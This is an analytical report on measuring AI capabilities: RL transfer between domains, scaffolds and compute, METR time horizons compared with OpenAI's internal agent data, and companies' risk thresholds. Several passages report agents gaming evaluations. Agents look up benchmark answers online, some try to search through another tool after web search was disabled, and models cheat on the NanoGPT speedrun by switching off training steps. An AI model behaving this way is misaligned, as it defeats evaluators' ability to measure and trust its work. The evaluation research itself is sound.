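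The model learns only from differences between attempts. If the reward is pass or fail and all eight attempts at a task fail, the model learns nothing from that task. A model that passes 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Partial credit helps because some failed attempts get further than others.

Reinforcement learning can widen existing gaps between domains, because a model can improve where it sometimes succeeds but may stay at zero where it never does. Liu and colleagues' model almost never completed a laboratory task at first, and extensive reinforcement learning didn't help. They had to show it expert demonstrations before it could learn from its own attempts.

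The checking program in step 3 is also most of what a benchmark needs. A list of correct answers can be used to score a mathematics test or to train a model, and a set of software tests can be used the same way for coding. Domains with good checkers therefore tend to get both effective training and many benchmarks, so scores rise most where they are easiest to collect. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described this pattern. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25% within the year, while success rates in simulated customer service and similar workplace tests were still below 40%.

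Developers can also use a reward model, a second AI model trained on human preferences, to score work that has no exact answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calls such rewards fragile. They can favour irrelevant features such as length, and a model in training may learn to score higher without doing better work. Some developers avoid the problem by choosing tasks they can check. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent on code, tool use and search, and discarding runs whose results were only weakly verified. Work that is hard to verify would have little influence on this stage of training.

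### Perception and tools

An agent can also fail because it can't make sense of what it sees. Poor perception probably explains part of the computer-use gap, but most tests don't separate it from planning and knowledge. Liu and colleagues found a clearer example in Sokoban. When they showed the puzzle to their model as a grid of symbols, training produced no meaningful improvement. When they listed the coordinates of the walls, boxes and player instead, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 48.5%. Anyone who had tried only the grid could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't learn to plan.

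Poor tools can also hide an ability. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find details of a particular AI model. With ordinary web search, it changed its query over six turns and found only a superficial description. With a tool that searched a model library directly, it found the full record, which didn't require any more skill at research.

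### From mathematics to other domains

In 2025, many models were improving quickly at mathematics, but it was unclear whether they were improving at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that many of the gains did not transfer. They then trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while the other made its own attempts and got a reward for correct answers.

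| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Both copies of the model improved by about 40 points at contest mathematics, but the one trained to imitate solutions became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts and so stays closer to what it already does, which probably helps it keep its other skills.

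Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning to give answers in the expected form. The original model had no training as an assistant, so this could explain part of the large rise in its score on one planning test, from 10.7% to 65.4%, after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, checked for this on a smaller model from the same family. On a mathematics test, badly formatted answers fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Most of the improvement was therefore in reasoning.

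Yin and colleagues also separated the effect of the training questions from that of the reward. They used 5,000 prompts and the same training method in every run.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics problems with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat requests scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

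Mathematics training raised the coding score by 24 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. It also improved chat, but much less than chat training did. The model trained on chat did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, even though it never saw a correct answer. Training with checked answers gave a clearer advantage only on the hardest contest problems, where the mathematics-trained model scored 14.3% and the chat-trained model scored 11.7%.

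Checkable rewards may therefore be less essential than their popularity suggests, at least for a small model early in its training. Yin and colleagues think a good reward model may itself recognise sound reasoning. They also found that 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and code. One likely reason is that the training mainly brought out skills the model already had. Leading commercial models have already had a lot of this training, so more training on mathematics might improve their coding much less.

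Other experiments gave different results for code. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but made coding 3.23% worse. Training on mathematics, logic puzzles and code together gave the steadiest results. Transfer to science looks more consistent. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), training on mathematics raised GPQA scores by about five points, nearly as much as training on science.

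The order of training also matters. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), mathematics training raised one model's mathematics score from 40.2 to 48.1 and its question-answering score from 38.9 to 47.3. Training on question answering then raised the question-answering score to 53.4 but lowered the mathematics score to 47.6. A short return to mathematics training raised the mathematics score to 48.8 and left the question-answering score almost unchanged. An ability that declines after new training may therefore be easy to recover.

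### When agents gain or lose other skills

Transfer between agent tasks has been less reliable. Training Liu and colleagues' model on shopping raised its shopping score by about 24 points but more than halved its success at household chores. Training it on Sokoban reduced its shopping success from 34.4% to 15.0%.

One plausible reason models become uneven, according to *Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual tasks, is that training can teach a default strategy that works in one domain and is wrong in another. In that study, training only on geometry transferred poorly and made some other skills worse, while broader kinds of training helped more.

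Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details to about half of the training runs, such as a remark that a wall was blue. The model had to pick out what mattered, as it would in an unfamiliar setting. After Sokoban training with these distractions, its success rate on shopping tasks was 24.8%, compared with 15.0% without them. Even with them, the rate was almost ten percentage points lower than before the training.

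The best evidence that gains carry over between quite different kinds of long work comes from Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real code, rose by 5.8 points.

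The trained model reread less, wrote shorter changes to the code, and was almost twice as likely to run a formal test. These habits are useful in office work too. Ritchie and colleagues think that long tasks taught the model to keep track of its goals and check its work, but they call this a hypothesis because they didn't compare long office tasks with short ones.

Mehta and colleagues found similar changes within coding. Their model improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried, including SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours. It completed five of SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks, compared with one before training, though none of its training tasks were nearly as large. On another benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Training seems to have improved the model's ability to finish such work more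 than its knowledge of programming.

Both studies come from Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, so independent replication would be valuable. Mehta and colleagues also tested their model only on coding, and a version tuned for coding could have become worse at something else.

These experiments suggest that gains carry over when two domains need the same working habits or kind of reasoning. Other abilities are more likely to decline when training is narrow, relies on imitation, or teaches shortcuts that fail in other domains.

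### One agent for several domains

Most benchmarks give an agent only the tools that its task needs. People using a general assistant don't label their requests as "search" or "coding", so the agent has to choose from all its tools. Li and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance by giving ten models tasks from seven benchmarks, first with only the tools for the task's domain and then with the tools for every domain at once.

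| Model | Reasoning (MathHay) | Tool use (Tau2-Bench) | Web research (BrowseComp) | Plain average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 60.0 → 32.0 | 45.0 → 27.4 | 61.4 → 45.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 → 24.0 | 50.0 → 46.0 | 10.0 → 8.9 | 43.6 → 35.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.0 → 36.0 | 49.0 → 48.0 | 16.2 → 23.1 | 48.4 → 48.0 |

With the full set of tools, GPT-5 lost its 13-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half its reasoning score, though its results on both coding benchmarks stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at web research, partly because it found uses for tools that came from other domains. (Li and colleagues report a 7% fall in its average, but they appear to have weighted the benchmarks differently in the two conditions.)

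These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle a large set of tools better. But the results show how testing skills separately can overstate general autonomy, because an agent may have every skill in its profile and still fail to recognise which one a request needs.

### Model, scaffold and computing budget

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran newer models in the same general agent on three benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, he also ran a scaffold designed for that benchmark. The scaffold organised the model's records by level and attempt, made the model keep a written description of how the game worked, and restarted failed games automatically, but it provided no extra rules or solutions.

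Each cell gives the score and, in brackets, the number of tokens used, in millions, weighted roughly by price. "High", "extra high" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 27.6% (9.4) | 50.5% (16.1) | 70.8% (16.3) | 89.6% (15.3) |
| Designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2% (64.1) | 71.1% (63.6) | 92.2% (27.0) | 97.9% (26.3) |

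With the general scaffold, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from high to extra high added 23 points. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting then added 20. Keeping GPT-5.5 and switching to the special scaffold instead would have added 21, at about four times the cost. A leaderboard score of 71% could therefore come from a newer model with a general scaffold or an older model with a scaffold built for the test. Only the first would be much evidence of how well the model performs elsewhere.

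The special scaffold's advantage was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol at its max setting, but scores were so close to 100% that little improvement was possible. Automatic restarts alone closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the two kinds of agent. The general agent already had instructions on when to restart but used them less effectively.

A model can also look uneven because its settings affect domains differently. When Rodionov replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the general agent and kept the setting at extra high, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 20 points, the score for command-line tasks rose by only 1.5, and the score for solving mazes fell by 3. GPT-5.6 Sol spent less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on the mazes, but this doesn't seem to explain the fall, because on its max setting it scored nine points higher than on extra high and spent slightly less. An agent that solves a maze quickly stops early,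 so how much it spends depends partly on how well it does.

More computing can improve a model's results, but it doesn't always. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 18 on the scientific creativity test in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* without extended reasoning, and between 31 and 35 with it. But Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped improving when made to keep working, and sometimes lost correct answers they had reached in shorter runs. Comparing models at a single computing budget can therefore favour one just because that budget suits it.

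### Finding out where a gain came from

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 15 points higher than the last one at coding. The model may have better general ability, it may have had more training in coding, or the company may have become better at elicitation. An evaluator could test these explanations by running both models under the same conditions on coding and on held-out domains, which are kinds of work that neither model is likely to have trained for. These invented results show what each explanation would predict:

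| Main cause of the gain | Coding, company's own set-up | Coding, same scaffold and limits | Held-out domains, same scaffold and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better general ability | +15 | +15 | +12 |
| More training in coding | +15 | +15 | +1 |
| Better elicitation | +15 | +2 | +1 |

The evaluator should choose the held-out domains before seeing any results and write new tasks for them. Testing several domains that vary in their similarity to coding would be better than testing one, because the office experiment suggests that training in one domain can improve working habits in another. The evaluator could then find, for example, that a gain extends to other long computer tasks but not to science questions.

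"Equal budgets" should mean equal limits on tokens or money, since a model that finishes early will spend less. The evaluator should repeat the test at several limits and with at least two scaffolds, because a scaffold designed around the old model could disadvantage the new one. If a weakness might come from perception, the evaluator should present some tasks both as images and as text.

An agent that can call on specialised software needs a further check. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) scores the model alone, the agent, and a specialist model that the agent can use. It then calculates how much of the gap the agent closed:

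share of gap closed = (agent − model alone) / (specialist − model alone)

If the model alone scores 40, the specialist 80 and the agent 70, the agent has closed 75% of the gap between the model and the specialist. The whole system produces the 30-point gain, so the model might not keep it in a domain without a good specialist. The formula only makes sense when the specialist is better than the model alone.

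Evaluators also have to keep agents from looking up the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching online for the benchmark instead of solving the task. Rodionov turned off web search, but in 15 of 8,424 runs the agent tried to search through another tool that was still available. He excluded every batch that contained such a run.

Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so they can't be sure that a domain was held out of training. They can run a stronger experiment on an openly available model by training one copy on coding and another on unrelated work, then testing both in every domain. If only the first improves at coding and neither improves elsewhere, domain training is the likely cause of the coding gain.

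Either test needs many tasks and repeated runs. With 100 tasks per domain and success rates near 50%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about seven points. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Mehta and colleagues measured a score of 26.5% for the original Kimi model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks, while the benchmark's public leaderboard listed the same model with the same scaffold at 31.0%. The 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the gain they reported on SWE-Bench Pro.

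## What happens in real AI research work

AI companies use agents to help build their next models, and a few now publish how often those agents succeed. We can therefore compare test results with everyday work in the same field. In November 2026, METR's tests suggested that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

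When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, it warned that its tests might not match ordinary work. It noted that models couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as acting as a remote executive assistant.

### METR's longer tasks

By early 2026, METR's suite was running short of tasks that the best models failed. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results that included more open-ended work and tasks that take people much longer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold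 per year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is probably more reliable than their level. METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon would become 17 hours or 92 hours.

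Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could distort the horizons' growth rate as well as their level.

Even a reliable growth rate may apply only to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models had no external tools, though the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

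### Work that calls for judgement

METR's update also includes a task of this harder kind, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. To do this well, a model has to choose something worth measuring, foresee how an agent might cheat, and make sure that a high score reflects what the evaluation is meant to measure. A program can't check whether anyone would learn much from the finished evaluation, only whether it runs.

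The press accounts disagree about how well the best models did. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal, no model cleared the bar. Newsroom America's two statements are compatible if a design can be just good enough to pass without being good enough for METR to use. On that reading, models have improved a great deal at designing evaluations but still can't design ones METR would use.

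The number of designs matters too. If METR's staff had scored ten designs and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, whereas if they had found none useful among 50, it could be no higher than about 6%. It would also help to know how often the same staff would find a colleague's first draft useful, because many human ideas for evaluations probably fail as well.

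In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These arguments have no answer key, so the model has to notice a weak premise or a missing step itself. A researcher needs a similar skill to judge whether the conclusion of a colleague's draft follows from the experiment.

Developers also find it hard to train models for this kind of work, because no program can check the results. Progress is hard to measure for the same reason. Matt Putz of METR told reporters that he expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

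### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI has data on tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents during their own work. The table gives the percentage that agents completed without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates, whereas METR times professionals on many of its tasks and sets a scoring rule in advance. Errors in the estimated times would make task length seem to matter less than it does.

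Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at a constant 10% of one kind of task and 60% of another. If the easier kind grew from 26% to 72% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% although the agents hadn't improved at all. That would be a big shift in the mix of tasks over seven months, but researchers' use of agents also changed a lot, with the average running time of agents per researcher rising elevenfold between May and October.

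Changes in the work people delegate can also hide progress. As people come to trust an agent, they may give it harder tasks, so its success rate could stay the same or fall even as its ability rises.

OpenAI's results vary even more by the kind of task than by its length. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two figures that complete the range.

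| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Task length may explain some of this variation, because checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing code to serve a model. But it is unlikely to explain all of it. In October, success fell only from 46% to 35% when tasks were twice as long. At that rate, serving tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as monitoring tasks to explain the difference between 79% and 25%.

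The pattern also counts against a popular explanation of where agents do well. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they perform best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. OpenAI's agents did badly at writing serving code, although engineers can run and test such code, and did much better at work that is harder to check automatically. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, compared with 43% for building research infrastructure.

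This suggests that "easy to check" is too simple a description of what agents can do in a real company, where new code has to work with a lot of existing software. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, because the communication tasks may have been shorter, and a person may accept a decent summary more readily than code with a small bug.

### Who has the ideas

A high success rate on the tasks people delegate to agents is weak evidence of how well agents would do the tasks people keep for themselves. In its September report, OpenAI sorted agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Agents were doing more in many parts of the process, but they still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

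For the November report, OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two models came from. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

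These accounts are people's recollections of shared work, and it's often hard to say who had an idea first. But they are some of the only direct evidence on a part of research that success rates barely measure. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Agents can be very useful long before they can run a project. In one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The agents' speed and number probably help explain this preference. By October, the average researcher was using 5.7 "agent workdays" (eight hours of continuous running each) per calendar day, equivalent to almost two agents working around the clock. But TechRadar notes that the agents need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people need a lot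 of effort to correct.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do alone. He uses current models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. He then compares this estimate with the 80% horizon of companies' own agents. At OpenAI, the agents' horizon is about 16 minutes, while the benchmark estimate is roughly nine hours, or 33 times as long. At Google, the agents' horizon is about nine minutes and the benchmark estimate is roughly six hours, or 41 times as long.

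He thinks the main cause is that real work is messy in ways benchmarks tend to leave out. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

Naam's rule for converting index scores into horizons could be wrong for the newest models, but this can't explain the gap. On METR's own chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of four hours, already 15 times as long as 16 minutes. Naam also has data from two companies, although Google has published figures for only one period.

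So the gap is real, but some of it may come from differences in how METR and the companies measure length and success.

### Why the two horizons differ

The human times may refer to different kinds of people. METR times professionals who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. METR found a large difference when it compared its contractors with its own maintainers. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for as much as a tenfold gap, which would still leave a factor of more than three unexplained.

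Familiarity should matter less on longer tasks. Suppose a newcomer needs eight hours to learn a codebase. A job that takes an insider one hour then takes the newcomer nine, which is nine times as long, but a 40-hour job takes 48, which is only 20% longer. Familiarity could explain much of the difference between 16 minutes and nine hours, but it would be a poor explanation for a large gap on week-long projects.

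Real assignments can also be impossible or badly explained, while METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. If 15% of assignments are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to about two thirds. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such assignments and for faults in the agents' tools, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the 80% horizon is so sensitive to these failures that a modest error in his allowance could change the gap a great deal.

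Success can also mean different things. Automated tests check what code does, while a colleague also cares whether others can read and maintain it. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

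If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, even on one-minute tasks. The agent would then have no 80% horizon, however long that horizon was under automatic scoring. A stricter standard can therefore eliminate a horizon rather than just shorten it. The comparison is harsh, though, because many rejected changes may need only small repairs, and maintainers reject some human work too.

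Naam's explanation is messiness, and METR's earlier work supports it. If the effect of messiness Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025 continued beyond the range of their tasks, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on their average task would succeed only about 4% of the time on a task as messy as writing a good research paper. Lee points out that goals in real workplaces may also change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

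The choice of tasks could bias the comparison in the other direction. METR gives agents every task in its suite, whereas OpenAI's researchers can do the work themselves when they expect an agent to fail. If they often do, the success rate on delegated tasks overstates the share of the company's research that agents could do, and the true gap is even larger than Naam's.

### Whether the gap is growing

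The four percentages in OpenAI's report are enough to roughly estimate its agents' horizons. The figures below come from METR's formula, with assumed typical task lengths of 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other.

| Rough horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

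How fast progress looks depends almost entirely on the success rate required. At a 50% success rate, agents at OpenAI were improving nearly as fast as models on METR's tests, but at 80% they hardly improved.

The 50% estimate is more reliable than the 80% estimate, because agents succeeded at 46% of the shorter tasks, which is close to 50%. The 80% estimate extends a line through two points to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group. Rounding in the published percentages alone means the October 80% figure could be anywhere from 13 to 21 minutes. Agents also improved more on the longer tasks between March and October, which flattened the curve and would by itself hold the 80% figure down.

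Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% could still be correct. Agents may have improved at difficult work while still failing some easy tasks because of vague instructions or broken tools. Someone who wants to hand over routine work without checking it would then have gained little since March, while someone who can check the results and discard the failures would have gained a lot.

The gap also looks smaller at 50%. If METR's "working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours at OpenAI. But the gap may still be growing. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and OpenAI's every five, the ratio between them nearly doubles each year.

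These comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from any one cause, because METR and OpenAI use different tasks, standards of success and estimates of human time. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its results are better evidence of whether models are improving, while OpenAI's are better evidence of how often its researchers can leave a job to an agent. A model might improve steadily on METR's suite without becoming more dependable at OpenAI, and OpenAI's success rate could rise just because its researchers had learned what to delegate.

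To separate the causes, OpenAI could choose a random sample of real assignments, save the code and instructions as they were at the start, and give copies to agents, to researchers who know the project and to qualified newcomers. Automatic tests and experienced colleagues could score all the results. Comparing the two groups of people would show the effect of familiarity with the project, and comparing the two kinds of scoring would show the effect of a stricter standard. Including some work that researchers had chosen not to delegate would show how much their choice of what to delegate affects the results.

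### Comparing costs on an open project

METR has also tried a measure that falls between a fixed test and everyday work. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

Suppose a person can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent. An agent makes it 1% faster after spending $1,000 and 1.2% faster after spending $3,000, then finds no further improvements. A person would also reach 1.2% with $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With $10,000, the person would reach 4% and the agent would still be at 1.2%.

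METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the results. Since May 2024, 82 successive records had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for a 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. According to the interviews, most of that time was spent on ideas that failed.

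Six models then worked on an already highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many weren't very original. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 and described most of the rest as adjusting settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

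These results fit the pattern on RE-Bench, where agents beat experts when both had a small time budget and lost when both had a large one. They also account for cost, which a success rate leaves out. An agent that finds a 1% speedup for $500 is very different from one that spends $5,000 on it. But the estimate depends heavily on what the speedup would cost a person, which METR considers very uncertain. If a 1% speedup cost a person half as much, the horizon in the invented example would fall from $3,000 to about $1,300.

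The human figures may also be inconsistent. METR estimates the total human effort on the project at $250,000. Going from 45 minutes to less than two minutes takes more than 300 successive improvements of 1%, so each would have cost about $800 or less, not $2,500. Improvements may have become more expensive as the easy ones ran out, or the estimates may be wrong. If improvements did become more expensive, the latest models would have had little chance of matching the early volunteers' returns, because the models started near the end.

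The results are also out of date for the best models, because METR didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or anything later. The speedrun has one clear goal and a precise measure of success, so it doesn't test the judgement needed to choose a worthwhile project.

Another limitation is that the agents worked alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. In theory, a person who chose carefully when to use an agent could do better than either alone, but METR's earlier work showed that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it.

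*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human time is becoming harder to measure as tasks get longer and probably doesn't account for everything that makes a task hard. Among several alternatives, it recommends tracking the combined human and AI cost of completing a task, which would cover work that humans and AI do together.

Combined cost would also make OpenAI's success rates easier to interpret. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours at $150 an hour, or $450, and an agent attempts it for $60 and succeeds 46% of the time. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average cost is $378, so delegating saves money. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average cost rises to $528, which is more than the researcher would spend working without the agent.

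## How risk rules use general and domain measures

AI companies have to decide when a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the loss of human control over AI development. The largest companies have written rules that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. To set a threshold, a company has to choose how to summarize the model's profile of abilities, and the right summary depends on how the harm would happen.

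### With help or alone

Suppose an attack on a business has three steps. The attacker exploits a flaw in its software, tricks an employee into revealing a password, and then works inside the network for several days. Two invented models have these success rates:

| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the software | 90% | 60% |
| Tricking the employee | 20% | 60% |
| Working in the network for days | 20% | 60% |
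| Plain mean | 43% | 60% |
| Whole attack, with a criminal doing the last two steps | 73% | 49% |
| Whole attack, with the model alone | 4% | 22% |

The last two rows assume that the steps are independent and that the criminal succeeds at each of their own steps 90% of the time.

The criminal gains more from the specialist, because they need only its best skill. A model with a low average score can therefore still enable this kind of misuse if it is very strong in one domain. If the models act alone, the all-rounder is about six times as likely to finish the attack. The specialist succeeds at each of its two weak steps only 20% of the time, so it can't finish the attack more often than that.

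This limit holds only while nothing else supplies the missing skill. If the specialist found a ready-made kit for fake login pages that raised its success rate with employees from 20% to 80%, it would complete 14% of attacks alone instead of 4%.

The risk from faster AI research is different because no single job has to succeed from start to finish. Agents that complete half their tasks can still greatly speed up a company's research if people choose the tasks and fix the failures. Neither the agents' strongest skill nor their weakest measures this speedup well. The rate at which the company's models improve is a more direct measure.

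### From autonomy to named dangers

The first rules treated autonomy as a danger in its own right. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, one trigger for stronger safeguards was early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined these signs as an overall success rate of 50% on a set of test tasks. Because this is an average, a model could reach it while lacking a skill that self-replication requires.

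OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each model from Low to Critical in each category, and the highest rating became the model's overall level. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also made autonomy one of four domains. Its autonomy threshold described a complete task, in which a model acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

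All three companies later moved away from this approach:

| Developer | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Autonomy became a checkpoint that led to more testing, and AI research got its own threshold |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Autonomy was no longer a separate domain. Weapons, cybersecurity and AI research remained, with a new approach to models that might deceive people |
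| OpenAI | April 2025 | The main categories became biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy became a subject for further research |

Anthropic revised its thresholds again in March 2025. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company would add protections if a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. It would also do so if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI progress too much.

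The change makes sense because autonomy matters for safety mostly through what the agent can do with it. An agent that spends a week sorting invoices on its own is harmless. The newer thresholds still include autonomy, but they tie it to specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical in cybersecurity covers a model that finds unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develops working attacks on them without human intervention. A model that needed an expert at every stage would not qualify, however good its suggestions were.

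For AI research, the companies set their thresholds at very different heights.

| Developer | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
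| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past (the February 2025 version gave twice as fast as an example) |
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one |

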